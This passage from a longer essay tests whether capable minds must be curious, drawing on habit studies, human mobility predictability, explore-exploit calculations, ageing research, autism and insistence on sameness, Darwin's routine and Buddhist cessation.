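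That objection seems right, because if every repetition contains some novelty, no life could count as repetitive. Researchers have to measure how much people repeat at a stated level of detail. They also have to find out why people seek novelty, for example by observing them when it brings no status or other benefit, or when someone takes all variety away. There is plenty of evidence about repetition but much less about motives.

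### How much of life people repeat

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking. They counted an action as a habit if the student did it nearly every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of actions in the first study, in which 70 students listed one action each hour, and 43% in the second, in which 209 students listed everything they were doing at the time.

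Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, defined habit differently and found a higher figure. They questioned 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week, and asked separately whether habit had triggered an action and whether it had helped the person carry the action out smoothly. Habit triggered 65% of actions and helped people carry out 88% smoothly. People also intended 76% of their actions. A press release, CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025), reports a 46% overlap between habit and intention. If that is a share of all actions, people intended about 70% of the actions that habit triggered.

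None of this reveals much about curiosity, because a student who reads in the same corner of the library every evening has a habit whatever the book is. Habits also free people to think about something else. In Wood and colleagues' first study, students were thinking about unrelated matters during 60% of their habitual actions but only 29% of the others. They may have been solving a problem or replaying an argument with a flatmate. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking reported slightly fewer habits in that study (correlation −0.24, just short of statistical significance), but there was no such relationship in the larger second study.

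Phone records cover many more people, and at first sight they suggest that human life is extremely repetitive. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010) used three months of records from 45,000 people, with the nearest phone tower as a rough guide to each person's hourly location. It measured uncertainty about a person's location as entropy, in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely places. If people had moved at random among the places they visited, the typical entropy would have been about 6 bits, or 2⁶ = 64 places. The real figure was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 places.

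A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, converts this entropy into a ceiling on prediction. If S is the entropy, N is the number of places, and Π is the largest share of hours that any method could predict correctly, then:

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

Here H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) is the uncertainty about whether a prediction is right. The other term is the uncertainty about where the person is when it is wrong. With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the terms are about 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly 0.8 bits. The ceiling for a typical user is therefore about 93%. This ceiling was the same for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres as for people who moved within about ten.

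Much of this predictability comes from staying put. Someone who sleeps from eleven until seven is in one place for eight hours, and a method that always predicts no change will almost always be right. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) shows the size of this effect in precise location data from 454 Danish students. The upper limit on accuracy was about 95% for predicting where a student would be 15 minutes later, but only 68% for predicting where a student would go next, which excludes time spent in one place. A standard method predicted the next place correctly about 40% of the time. Between 20% and 25% of moves were to places the student had not visited before during the study. Over a year, students visited about 200 places on average, about 70% of them only once.

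The same students therefore look habitual or exploratory depending on the question asked, so both Hanson and his critics could have cited them.

Alessandretti, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility*, found a similar mixture over longer periods among about 40,000 people. At any given time, a person had about 25 familiar places, and this number hardly changed even as the places themselves did. Depending on the dataset, between 7% and 20% of newly discovered places became familiar, while other familiar places dropped out at about the same rate. The total number of places a person had visited grew roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 0.7. Someone who visits 100 places in the first year of tracking would reach about 162 by the end of the second. People therefore keep discovering new places, but more slowly as time passes. These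 discoveries need not come from curiosity, since a new place may be a dentist's surgery or a friend's new flat.

Shopping is a better test of choice, because the alternatives are on the same shelf and cost little to try. Riefer, Prior and colleagues (2017), in *Coherency-maximizing exploration in the supermarket*, followed more than 280,000 shoppers over several years as they bought products such as coffee, yogurt and toilet paper. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprinted, the longer shoppers had been buying one product, the less likely they were to try another. Someone who explores sensibly should instead become more willing to try alternatives over time, since products change and old knowledge goes out of date. The shoppers also preferred coupons for alternatives when they had only recently settled on a product.

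Riefer and colleagues' explanation is that people adjust their preferences to match their choices. A shopper who keeps buying one coffee comes to like it more, which makes switching less attractive, even if another coffee would have suited them better from the start. If so, some routines persist because repetition strengthens the preference for them, and a fixed habit is poor evidence that someone once searched the alternatives well.

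### When repetition is the best policy

Other routines are what a good explorer would end up with. Suppose a diner has N restaurant visits left and wants the highest total value from them. The diner knows one restaurant that is worth k a visit. Another, untried restaurant is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 a visit, and one visit will reveal its value.

1. Staying with the known restaurant is worth kN.
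2. A first visit to the new one is worth 0.5 on average.
3. After that, the diner goes to whichever is better. With probability k, the new restaurant is no better, and the diner goes back to the old one, which is worth k. With probability 1 − k, the new one is better, and is then worth (1 + k)/2 on average. Each later visit is therefore worth k² + (1 − k)(1 + k)/2, which simplifies to (1 + k²)/2.
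4. Trying the new restaurant is worth 0.5 + (N − 1)(1 + k²)/2 in total.

If the known restaurant is worth 0.6 per visit and the diner has N visits left, trying the new one makes each later visit worth 0.68, for a total of 0.68N − 0.18. This is more than 0.6N when N is greater than 2.25, so exploring is better with three or more visits left. If the known restaurant is worth 0.9, each later visit is worth 0.905, and the total is 0.905N − 0.405. This is more than 0.9N only when N is greater than 81, because the diner gives up 0.4 on the first visit and gains only 0.005 on each later one.

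These thresholds stay the same if there are many untried restaurants that the diner cannot tell apart beforehand. After each trial, the diner has fewer visits left and a favourite that is at least as good as before, so if one more trial is not worth making now, no later trial will be either.

The best of n restaurants of this kind is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so a diner typically needs only nine trials to find one worth 0.9. Someone who eats out once a week and plans to move away in a year should then stop looking. A new neighbour would see this person always go to the same place and would not know that they had tried eight others first.

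Routine can therefore result from good exploration. The calculation does not depend on whether the diner enjoyed the search, so a person who loved trying new food, a person who dreaded it and a machine that felt nothing would all stop at the same point, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. To tell these diners apart, someone would have to offer them information that was interesting but could not improve their dinners.

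The calculation also assumes that restaurants never change. In practice, chefs leave and diners' tastes change, so even a contented regular should occasionally try somewhere else. People slowly replace their familiar places, which fits this advice better than the behaviour of the shoppers studied by Riefer and colleagues.

### Whether older people explore less

Yudkowsky wondered in his essay whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to exploit their discoveries. A commenter in their sixties reported almost the reverse, saying that they tolerated boredom less than before but had to work much harder to find anything new and interesting.

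The restaurant calculation gives some idea of how much a shorter future should matter. Rearranging it, another trial is worthwhile when:

N − 1 > (2k − 1)/(1 − k)²

A 75-year-old who expects ten more years of weekly dinners has about 520 visits left, and should keep trying new restaurants until their favourite is worth about 0.96. A 25-year-old with sixty years of dinners ahead should stop at about 0.98. The difference is tiny, so a short future poorly explains why an old person never tries a new restaurant. It better explains why they would not start a medical degree, which takes a lot of time and money and brings its benefits only years later.

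Experience is another explanation, and probably a better one for restaurants, because the 75-year-old has had fifty more years to find a good place. A third possibility is cognitive decline, which could make new situations more tiring or harder to learn from.

Older people may not be more habitual than younger people in everyday life. Quinn and Wood (2005), in *Habits Across the Lifespan*, expected habits to increase with age and had 100 people aged 17 to 79 keep hourly diaries for two days. Habits made up 47% of their actions, and this share was almost unrelated to age (a correlation of 0.09). Older people were slightly more likely to do things they did not do often. Having a job increased the share of habits, while living with other people seemed to reduce it, probably because they interrupt. Song et al. also found no age differences in the predictability of people's movements. But only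 5% of Quinn and Wood's participants were 60 or over, and they recruited through a fitness club, so they could easily have missed a change that comes late in life or with poor health.

In laboratory tasks, exploration more often declines with age. Mata, Wilke and Czienskowski (2013), in *Foraging Across the Life Span*, reported a trend in this direction both when people searched an external environment and when they searched their own memories.

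Mizell, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Impacts of Healthy Cognitive Aging on Directed and Random Exploration*, come closer to separating the explanations. They compared 51 people aged 65 to 74 with 32 people aged 18 to 25. Participants saw a few results from each of two slot machines, sometimes more from one than the other, and then had either one or six free choices between them. A person who explores sensibly should pick the less familiar machine more often when six choices remain than when only one does.

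Older people did this too, but they sought less information overall than younger people. Greater experience and having less time left to live don't easily explain the gap, because the machines were new to everyone and the games were equally long for both groups. About a quarter of the older participants hardly sought information, avoiding the more informative machine even when it was clearly the better choice, and they did worse as a result. The rest did about as well as the young. This suggests that a minority of older people have trouble exploring, perhaps because of cognitive decline, and that the milder caution of the others does them little harm. The older participants may also have brought a lifelong habit of choosing familiar things to a game where it did not help.

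Some direct evidence suggests that a shorter future changes what people want. In *Influence of Time on Social Preferences* (1999), Fung, Carstensen and Lutz asked people to choose between spending time with a family member, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have much in common, and the author of a book they had just read. Older people tended to choose the family member, but this preference disappeared when they imagined that a medical advance would give them twenty more years of good health. Young people who imagined that they were about to move far away chose more like older people. Cognitive decline cannot explain a preference that disappears when people imagine having more time. However, these were imaginary choices about company, and choosing a relative over an author is only weakly related to curiosity.

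### Curiosity in later life

Older people report being less curious than younger people. Chu, Tsai and Fung (2021), in *Association Between Age and Intellectual Curiosity*, found that people who felt they had less time ahead of them attached less importance to curiosity, and that this statistically accounted for some of the age difference. Because the study measured everything at about the same time, it cannot show that this feeling caused the lower curiosity.

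In *Curiosity Across the Adult Lifespan*, Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,200 people aged 20 to 84. They used a questionnaire to measure trait curiosity, or how curious someone is in general. To measure state curiosity, or momentary curiosity, they asked people how much they wanted to know the answer to each of a set of difficult trivia questions. Trait curiosity was lower in older people, but state curiosity was higher, and it rose most clearly after middle age.

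The two results are compatible. Questionnaires often ask whether people look for new experiences and challenges, and someone may stop doing that but still want to know which country first gave women the vote. Older people also know more, and people are often more curious about a question when they half know the answer.

The trivia result fits well with the explanation that some curiosity declines with age because people have less time left to use what they learn. A shorter future should not reduce interest in information that people want for its own sake, because that information is rewarding as soon as they learn it. If ageing reduces only people's interest in information for later use, an old person who has given up courses and travel may value discovery as much as ever, and would not count against the convergence claim.

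General cognitive decline fits the evidence less well, because fluid intelligence usually falls from early adulthood onwards, while interest in the trivia questions increased in the second half of life. A defender of convergence could reply that crystallized intelligence keeps growing for decades and could be driving the curiosity.

Neither study followed the same people as they aged, so some of the apparent effect of age may be a difference between generations. A 75-year-old in 2025 grew up in different conditions from a 25-year-old and had less schooling on average. People who answer surveys at 80 are also likely to be livelier than most people their age. Ageing gradually reduces the brain's dopamine receptors, and the evidence from Parkinson's patients suggests that this could weaken the drive to explore more than it impairs reasoning.

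### Fifteen minutes with nothing to do

Hanson's critics predicted that people would hate a truly static life. No one can ethically test this over years, but *Just Think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports a series of much shorter experiments. The researchers left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without a phone or book, and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. About half rated their enjoyment at or below the middle of the scale. Results were similar among people aged 18 to 77 recruited at a church and a farmers' market, and enjoyment was unrelated to age.

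In the best-known experiment, participants first tried out several stimuli, including a mild electric shock. Wilson and colleagues analysed only those who had said they would pay to avoid another shock. These participants then spent 15 minutes alone, during which they could press a button to shock themselves. Twelve of the 18 men and six of the 24 women did so at least once, and one man did it 190 times.

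*Is Thinking Really Aversive?* (Fox, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) replied that Wilson and colleagues had overstated their results. The average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so most people seem to have found the time neither very pleasant nor very unpleasant. The shock was mild, the group was small, and people may press a button in an otherwise empty room just because it is there.

Later studies support parts of both accounts. *Cross-Cultural Consistency and Relativity in the Enjoyment of Thinking Versus Doing* (Buttrick, Choi and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 2,500 people in 11 countries and found that in every country, people enjoyed solitary activities such as reading more than thinking for pleasure. In *Self-Inflicted Pain Out of Boredom* (2016), Nederkoorn, Vancleef and colleagues showed 69 people a boring, sad or neutral film, and those who watched the boring one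 gave themselves more shocks. But *Thinking About Thinking* (Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues, 2022) found that people enjoyed sitting and thinking more than they had expected to. People may therefore avoid empty time partly because they expect to dislike it more than they would.

Most people seem to dislike having nothing to do. That gives some support to John David Pressman's view that boredom pushes a mind out of a dead end. It gives less support to the idea that people love discovery, because participants in the shock experiment already knew how the shock felt, so pressing the button could teach them almost nothing. They were looking for stimulation. Hanson's contented people, unlike somebody in a bare room, get plenty of stimulation from a familiar job and a regular bar without having to learn anything. Tolerance for sameness also varies widely, and many autistic people prefer it.

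### Darwin's timetable

Charles Darwin spent five years sailing round the world on HMS *Beagle*, came home at 27, and never left Britain again. In 1842 he moved to a house in the village of Downe in Kent, where he lived for the remaining forty years of his life.

Charles Darwin's son Francis described his father's daily routine in *The Life and Letters of Charles Darwin* (1887). Darwin took a short walk, had breakfast alone at about a quarter to eight, and worked from eight until half past nine. He then read his letters and listened to a family member read a novel aloud. At half past ten he worked again until around noon, when he considered the main work of the day done. Afterwards he walked laps of a gravel path that he called the Sandwalk. In the afternoon he had fixed times for letters, rest, another walk and one more hour of work. In the evening he played two games of backgammon with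 his wife, Emma. He kept score for years, and in 1876 he told the botanist Asa Gray that he had won 2,795 games and she had won 2,490.

Judged only by his location, Darwin would have seemed one of the most predictable men in England. During those years he worked out and published his theory of evolution, spent eight years on barnacles, and studied orchids, climbing plants and insect-eating plants. At 72 he published a book on earthworms, whose hearing he had tested by having his family play them the piano and the bassoon. Monks keep equally strict timetables, but Darwin kept his to protect a few good hours for finding things out. He was often ill, and visitors or excitement could exhaust him. Inherited money and servants kept most other demands away.

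Darwin's life also resembles the restaurant calculation. He explored widely while he was young, found problems worth decades of work, and settled down to them. His repetitive days are not a counterexample to the convergence claim, because he kept exploring nature. A study that counted only his walks and meals would have missed that exploration.

Darwin's curiosity narrowed as he aged. In the autobiography he wrote in his sixties, he recalled that poetry had given him great pleasure until he was about thirty, but he could no longer bear to read a line of it. He now found Shakespeare so dull that it nauseated him, and he had almost lost his taste for pictures and music. He wrote that his mind seemed to have become a machine for grinding general laws out of facts. He regretted the change and called it a loss of happiness. He said that if he could live his life again, he would make it a rule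 to read some poetry and listen to some music at least once a week.

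## Insistence on sameness and focused interests in autism

Charles Darwin's routine suited his work, and most people's routines are similarly convenient. Routine matters far more to some autistic people, and an unannounced change of plan can spoil their whole day. Psychiatrists call this insistence on sameness. It seems to contradict the convergence claim, because many autistic people are highly intelligent. But many autistic people also spend much of their free time learning about a subject that fascinates them.

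### Kanner's children and the current criteria

The psychiatrist Leo Kanner published the first well-known description of autism in 1943, based on eight boys and three girls he had seen at Johns Hopkins. According to the University of Oregon's *Autistic Disturbances of Affective Contact, 1943*, the children preferred rigid routine to any novelty, and Kanner wrote of their "anxiously obsessive desire for the maintenance of sameness". Others had labelled all eleven feeble-minded, but Kanner disagreed, partly because several had astonishing memories for words, numbers or patterns, and partly because they had serious faces. When he followed them up in 1972, most were in institutions, where they had little chance to show what they could do. But one, Donald Triplett, went to college, worked in his family's bank, played golf and travelled widely.

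The current American psychiatric manual lists insistence on sameness as one of four kinds of restricted and repetitive behaviour. The others are repetitive movements or speech, intense and focused interests, and unusual reactions to sights, sounds and other sensations. A diagnosis requires at least two of the four, along with differences in social communication. An autistic person can therefore insist on sameness without having a focused interest, or the reverse. *Insistence on sameness, repetitive negative thinking and mental health* gives the example of someone who needs to watch recordings of old television programmes in a set order every day after coming home.

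Bayer and Dziobek (2026), in *Special Interests in Autism*, cite estimates that 75% to 95% of autistic people have focused interests, which many of them call special interests. The figure for insistence on sameness depends on how strong a preference must be to count, since there is no sharp line between insistence and ordinary habit. Most small children also insist on sameness. *Developmental heterochrony and the evolution of autistic perception, cognition and behavior* cites research in which such preferences peaked between the ages of two and four.

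Insistence on sameness seems to have little to do with intelligence. Richler, Huerta and colleagues (2010), in *Developmental trajectories of restricted and repetitive behaviors and interests in children with autism spectrum disorders*, followed 192 children from about age two to nine. Children who scored higher on non-verbal intelligence tests at age two made fewer repetitive movements, but their scores were unrelated to insistence on sameness. Eisenberg, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *Insistence on sameness relates to increased covariance of gray matter structure*, describe it as a separate trait that is prominent in autistic people without an intellectual disability.

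### Why change might cost more

One family of theories starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. Van de Cruys, Evers and colleagues (2014), in *Precise Minds in Uncertain Worlds*, use this idea to explain insistence on sameness:

1. The brain compares each prediction with what actually happens. The difference is a prediction error.
2. Some errors mean that the world has changed or that there is more to learn. Others are chance variations that will not recur, so the brain has to decide how much weight to give each error.
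3. In autistic people, the weight is high and hardly changes with the situation, so a chance variation causes as much learning as a real change.
4. Predictions that fit chance details soon fail, which produces more errors. Other people are especially hard to predict.
5. A fixed routine produces few errors, and is therefore a relief.

For example, suppose that a bus arrives at eight on average, with a random variation of about three minutes (one standard deviation, σ). Each day, a passenger revises the expected time:

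new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual arrival − old expectation)

Here α is the weight given to the error. Over many days, the passenger's typical error is σ√(2/(2 − α)). This is 3.1 minutes with a weight of 0.1, barely more than the unavoidable three, and about four minutes with a weight of 0.9. If the bus always came at exactly eight, σ would be zero and both passengers would be right every day once they had learned the time. A high weight therefore does no harm in a fixed routine, and it helps when the timetable itself changes. If the bus moves to ten past eight, the passenger with the high weight adjusts by nine minutes after one day, and the other by only one.

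Lawson and colleagues focus on a slightly different factor, volatility, which is how often people expect the rules themselves to change. In *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment* (Lawson, Mathys and Rees, 2017), they measured people's responses and pupil size, which increases with surprise. Autistic adults were less surprised than other adults when something violated their expectations. In the researchers' model, autistic adults tended to take an unlikely event as a sign that the rules had changed. A late bus doesn't startle someone who thinks the timetable changes every week, but that person can't rely on any timetable, so a routine they control may be especially valuable.

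The evidence for these theories is mixed. In *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* (2021), autistic adults moved and looked around as though they expected an unstable world. But *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder* (2023) found effects opposite to those Lawson had predicted. *Predicting emotional valence in autism* (2026) found no difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in how changeable they generally believed the world to be. It put the probability that autistic adults react more to sudden changes at 92.5%, just short of the researchers' threshold of 95%. In *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates* (2021), autistic adults adapted when a pattern reversed, but the researchers had told them that it might, which may have helped.

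Even if one of these theories is right, it explains only why change is unpleasant, and people who dislike disruption can still want to know things. Van de Cruys and colleagues go further, arguing that someone who gives every error the same weight cannot tell which errors lead to learning, so they will explore badly without guidance. They connect this with the "dark-room problem": a mind that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Most animals leave because they need food and can tolerate some surprise. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that autistic children may be content with something closer to the dark room, but they base this on caregivers' descriptions, and the children may see their own lives differently.

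### Students and hiding animals

In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Koolen and colleagues (2024) tested how a liking for sameness affects exploration. They gave 70 current or recent university students a game with four cartoon animals. A student picked an animal, which hid, and then guessed where it would reappear. Correct guesses earned no reward, and students could switch animals whenever they liked. Three animals followed patterns students could learn, with gradual drifts, sudden jumps or both. The places where the fourth reappeared were scattered so widely around one spot that practice hardly helped.

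Poli and colleagues used a model of each student's expectations to calculate learning progress:

learning progress = previous prediction error − current prediction error

A student who misses by 10 and then by 7 has made progress of 3. With the scattered animal, students keep making errors but make no lasting progress, so a student who wants to learn should switch to an animal whose pattern is becoming clearer.

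The students filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits, including insistence on sameness, and for 42 of them a parent filled one in too. Students whose parents rated them high on insistence on sameness were slower to abandon an animal. They left later, when they had stopped making progress. Low-rated students left early if progress was slow, and later if they expected to guess badly. The high-rated students improved more on the learnable patterns. Both groups preferred less familiar animals when choosing the next one.

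In this game, a liking for sameness went with persistence and better learning, not with an aversion to anything new. That is close to the opposite of what Van de Cruys and colleagues' argument about exploration would suggest. But the difference in learning was statistically significant only with the parents' ratings, not the students' own. Poli and colleagues also discarded data from later rounds once a student reported being bored, which left only the first of three rounds for 21 students. This makes sense in a study of curiosity, but the results therefore can't show who tolerates monotony best.

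A larger problem is that the researchers never asked whether any of the students were autistic. Bayer and Dziobek found that autistic adults averaged 39.2 on a common 50-point questionnaire about autistic traits, while non-autistic adults averaged 17.5, with a standard deviation of 8.8. If students' scores followed a bell curve like that of the non-autistic adults, we would expect fewer than one student in a group of 70 to reach the autistic average. Poli and colleagues used a different questionnaire, but their "high" scorers were probably mostly non-autistic people who liked routine a little more than their classmates did. A mild reluctance to switch may help someone finish learning a pattern, but a much stronger reluctance could stop them from starting a new one.

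### Attention on a few things at a time

Monotropism, a theory set out in 2005 by Dinah Murray, Mike Lesser and the autistic psychologist Wenn Lawson, explains both focused interests and insistence on sameness. Because attention is limited, a person's interests compete for it. Most people keep several interests moderately active at once. A monotropic person has fewer active at any moment, but each is much stronger. They notice a great deal about whatever they are attending to and may miss everything else, including someone calling their name. Moving to another subject takes time and effort, so an unexpected change that forces a switch is hard. A familiar routine needs little attention and doesn't interrupt the current interest.

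On this theory, avoiding change can serve inquiry, much as Darwin's timetable did. Meditators also hold their attention on one object, but they usually have to train themselves to do it. The theory fits the persistence of Poli and colleagues' students, but it has been tested less in experiments than the predictive accounts. *A few of my favorite things* used an attention task built around each participant's own interest and found that the interest did not stand out to autistic people more than to others. This counts against the idea that an interest automatically grabs attention, but it is less of a problem for a theory about what people do for hours once they are absorbed.

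### What people do with their interests

*Autistic interests* (Caldwell-Harris, 2026) analysed 260 posts from online forums, most of which answered questions such as "What are your special interests?" More than half mentioned academic topics, most often psychology. A similar share contained words about seeking knowledge, such as "learn", "read" or "research". One person wrote, "I can spend hours reading about cell biology, endlessly fascinated", and described drawing diagrams of how a particular protein would look in a cell. Another listed theology, greyhounds, Irish history and theoretical physics among their interests of the past few years. About a fifth of the posts covered at least four very different fields.

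The people who wrote these posts are clearly curious, though they may not be typical. Nearly nine in ten posts came from two forums for autistic women, and people who enjoy writing about their interests may also enjoy reading about them. Only 9% of posts mentioned interests as a way to relieve stress or boredom, but someone asked to list their interests has little reason to explain what purpose they serve.

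Bayer and Dziobek surveyed 60 autistic and 122 non-autistic adults about the purposes their interests serve. The autistic adults reported spending an average of 28.6 hours a week on their interests, and the non-autistic adults 14.2. The autistic group rated their interests higher both as a source of knowledge and as a way to cope with difficult feelings, so an interest can serve both purposes. They didn't report more joy from their interests, but they reported much more stigma and other bad consequences. Some participants found their interests compulsive or hard to put down. *Processes Associated with the Development of Depression in Autistic Individuals* suggests that moderate engagement may be best for mood, although this is still a hypothesis.

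The two groups also named different subjects. Autistic participants were about twice as likely to list history or education (40% versus 19%), and more than twice as likely to list science, technology or mathematics (38% versus 16%). Twenty-five non-autistic participants listed travel or exploration, compared with no autistic participants.

### Variety and depth

Wanting a wide range of new experiences (breadth of novelty) is different from wanting to pursue questions about one subject a long way (depth of inquiry). A tourist who visits thirty countries and reads nothing about them has breadth without much depth, while a person who eats the same lunch every day and spends the evenings studying a single protein has the reverse.

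The forum posts show that autistic people's interests can also be very varied, so it matters whether people choose the novelty. Someone may welcome a surprising fact about a protein, which they went looking for and can stop reading about at any time, but dread a fire alarm or a cancelled train, which they can't control.

Autistic people who combine insistence on sameness with deep interests are therefore poor counterexamples to the convergence claim. Many are highly capable and keep their preferences for life, but they concentrate their exploration rather than exploring little overall. They are better evidence against a version of the claim in which intelligence brings a love of variety. The patients who lost their drive after a brain injury had already built up their abilities, whereas autistic people who dislike change have usually disliked it since early childhood. Their lives show that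 a mind can become capable without much taste for variety, but not that it could do so without curiosity, since many of them were absorbed in some subject all along.

A defender could reply that such people value variety but find it too stressful, as someone with vertigo might love mountains. That is probably true of some, but the universal claim about variety holds only if it is true of every intelligent person who prefers sameness, which seems unlikely. The statistical claim is also better supported for depth than for variety, since Stanek and Ones found that intelligent people tend to like ideas but are hardly fonder of variety than other people.

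Even for depth, the claim depends on what counts as inquiry. Caldwell-Harris suggests that wiggling one's fingers in front of a light, which some autistic people do repeatedly, is a kind of experiment. That may be true for some of them, but hardly all repetition is experimentation. Someone who watches the same programmes in the same order every day would count against the claim for both variety and depth if they were highly intelligent, had no absorbing subject and were content on reflection. Such people may well exist, since Bayer and Dziobek cite estimates that 5% to 25% of autistic people have no special interest. But they would have little reason to answer a survey about their interests or join a forum thread about them.

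## Buddhist cessation

Buddhist monks and nuns choose to pursue the end of craving, whereas nobody sets out to become addicted or apathetic. They have trained for this for some 2,500 years, often giving up careers and families. A few have also trained for a state in which, by their accounts, they perceive and feel nothing. Many were highly capable, and they approved of the aim before they began, so they meet the test of reflective endorsement unusually well. It is harder to tell whether they stop being curious.

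### Craving and its end

*Cūļavedalla Sutta* (translated by Nanamoli and Bodhi, 1995) is a discourse from the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada, the main Buddhist tradition of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia. In it, a merchant named Visākha questions the nun Dhammadinnā, his former wife. According to the translators' notes, she became an arahant, or fully awakened person, soon after her ordination, and the Buddha declared her the best of his nuns at explaining his teaching.

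Visākha asks about the origin of "identity", meaning the body, feelings, perceptions, mental formations and consciousness that people cling to as themselves. Dhammadinnā answers that it comes from craving for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. When a person gives up craving completely, identity ends, and so does suffering. Because she includes craving for non-existence, the aim cannot simply be to stop existing.

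Wisdom Library's introduction to the *Visuddhimagga*, a Theravada Buddhist meditation manual, defines nibbana (nirvana in Sanskrit) as the extinction of the craving that gives rise to suffering. The word refers to a fire going out. According to the tradition, a practitioner reaches nibbana in four stages, becoming a stream-enterer, a once-returner, a non-returner and finally an arahant. *Calm and Insight*, a chapter of a modern survey by the Thai monk P. A. Payutto, calls this absolute liberation "cessation as severance".

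Whether an arahant could be curious depends on whether wanting to know is a kind of craving. Buddhist writers use a more neutral word, *chanda*, for the wish to do something, and consider it necessary for sustained effort. Arahants also still have feelings, and Dhammadinnā says that a tendency to lust underlies some pleasant feelings but not all of them. This resembles liking without wanting, although Robinson and Berridge developed that distinction to explain addiction. If the comparison holds, an arahant could enjoy learning a new fact but would not feel drawn to look for one or uncomfortable leaving a question open. Curiosity, as a felt wish to know, would then be much weaker or gone.

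### Seven days without perception or feeling

The attainment of cessation (*nirodha-samapatti*) is a temporary state. The monk Buddhaghosa described it in detail in the *Visuddhimagga*, which he compiled in about the fifth century. It builds on eight levels of deep concentration, the first four of which are called jhanas. In Ñāṇamoli's translation, *Visuddhimagga* (1956), a monk enters it as follows:

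1. After his meal, he sits down in a secluded place and enters the first jhana. On leaving it, he examines what it contained and sees it as impermanent, painful and not-self.
2. He does the same with each of the next levels, up to the seventh, which Buddhaghosa calls the base of nothingness.
3. He makes four preparations. He resolves that fire, thieves or rats will not harm other people's property in his care, that he will emerge if the monastic community needs him, and that he will emerge if the Buddha calls him. He also checks that he is not going to die within the next seven days.
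4. He enters the eighth level, "neither perception nor non-perception". After one or two moments there, consciousness stops.

If a meditator skips the preparations, he falls back to the seventh level. Dhammadinnā adds that he doesn't think about entering cessation at the time, because his earlier training leads him into it. She also says that the thinking that precedes speech stops first, then breathing, then perception and feeling, and that they return in the reverse order.

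The state lasts as long as the monk decided beforehand, usually seven days in Buddhaghosa's examples, unless he dies or somebody summons him. Buddhaghosa tells of an elder, Mahā Nāga, who entered cessation in a village hall that then caught fire. The other monks fled. The villagers shouted "What a lazy monk!" and put out the flames around him, and he emerged unharmed at the time he had chosen. In *With Kāmabhū (On the Cessation of Perception & Feeling)*, another discourse from the Canon, a monk explains that someone in this state, unlike a corpse, is still alive and warm, and his faculties are "bright & clear".

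This attainment and the lasting end of craving can occur separately. *The Benefits In Developing Understanding*, from another edition of Buddhaghosa's manual, lists the removal of mental defilements and the ability to enter cessation as different benefits. An arahant who has practised insight without mastering deep concentration cannot enter cessation. A non-returner who has mastered both can enter it, although he still has some attachments to lose. (Some early discourses connect the two more closely, describing a monk who enters cessation and then ends his remaining defilements through wisdom.)

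Temporary cessation is a poor counterexample to the convergence claim. A monk in this state does not explore, but he does not reason either. He is incurious in the same way as a patient under general anaesthetic, and the state ends within a week.

Buddhaghosa says that monks enter cessation because they are "wearied by the occurrence and dissolution of formations", or roughly, tired of experiences coming and going. Novelty would not help them, because they are weary of change itself. Their weariness therefore differs from the boredom that John David Pressman expects to push a mind towards something new.

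### Inquiry as a means

Buddhist training involves a great deal of investigation. The second of the Canon's seven "factors of awakening" is the investigation of *dhammas*, a word that covers both mental states and teachings. *Calm and Insight* describes knowledge as the goal of insight meditation. According to an introduction on Access to Insight, the Buddha repeatedly told people to accept his teaching only after examining it.

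But this investigation has a limited purpose. *The Water-Snake Simile* translates a discourse in which the Buddha imagines a traveller who builds a raft to cross dangerous water. Once across, the traveller should leave the raft behind rather than carry it on his head out of gratitude. The Buddha tells his monks to treat his teaching in the same way. He also compares people who study the teaching to win debates to a man who grabs a snake by the tail and gets bitten.

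The Buddha also refused to answer some questions. In the *Cula-Malunkyovada Sutta*, translated by Thanissaro, a monk named Malunkyaputta threatens to leave the order unless the Buddha tells him whether the universe is eternal, whether it is finite, whether the soul is the same as the body, and what happens to an awakened person after death. The Buddha compares him to a man shot with a poisoned arrow who won't let a surgeon remove it until he knows who shot him, how tall the archer was and what kind of feathers are on the shaft, and who would die before he found out.

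This is an argument about the value of information, which is zero when no answer could change what to do. Suppose that immediate surgery gives the man a 90% chance of survival, and that this falls to 50% by the time his friends have identified the archer. He needs the same operation whoever the archer was, so waiting for the answer only lowers his chance of survival by 40 percentage points. The Buddha applies the same reasoning to the question of whether the universe is eternal. Whatever the answer, people still age, grieve and die, and the same practice ends their distress.

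One of the wounded man's questions fits the argument badly, because a surgeon might want to know whether the arrow is ordinary, barbed or some other type before pulling it out. Which questions are useless depends on how well one already understands the problem. A meditator who is sure that cosmology has no bearing on suffering will never find out if it does. Yudkowsky and Soares's policy of low-effort investigation is meant to cover such cases, but the Buddha offers nothing similar for cosmology.

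Refusing to answer a question is different from not knowing or caring about the answer. In another discourse, the Buddha picks up a handful of leaves and says that the leaves in his hand are like what he has taught, and the leaves in the forest are like what he knows. He left out the rest because it does not help to end suffering.

The Canon also describes how the desire for awakening ends. When a brahmin objects that nobody could use desire to get rid of desire, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking. He had, and the desire subsided when he arrived. Ānanda says the desire for awakening works the same way.

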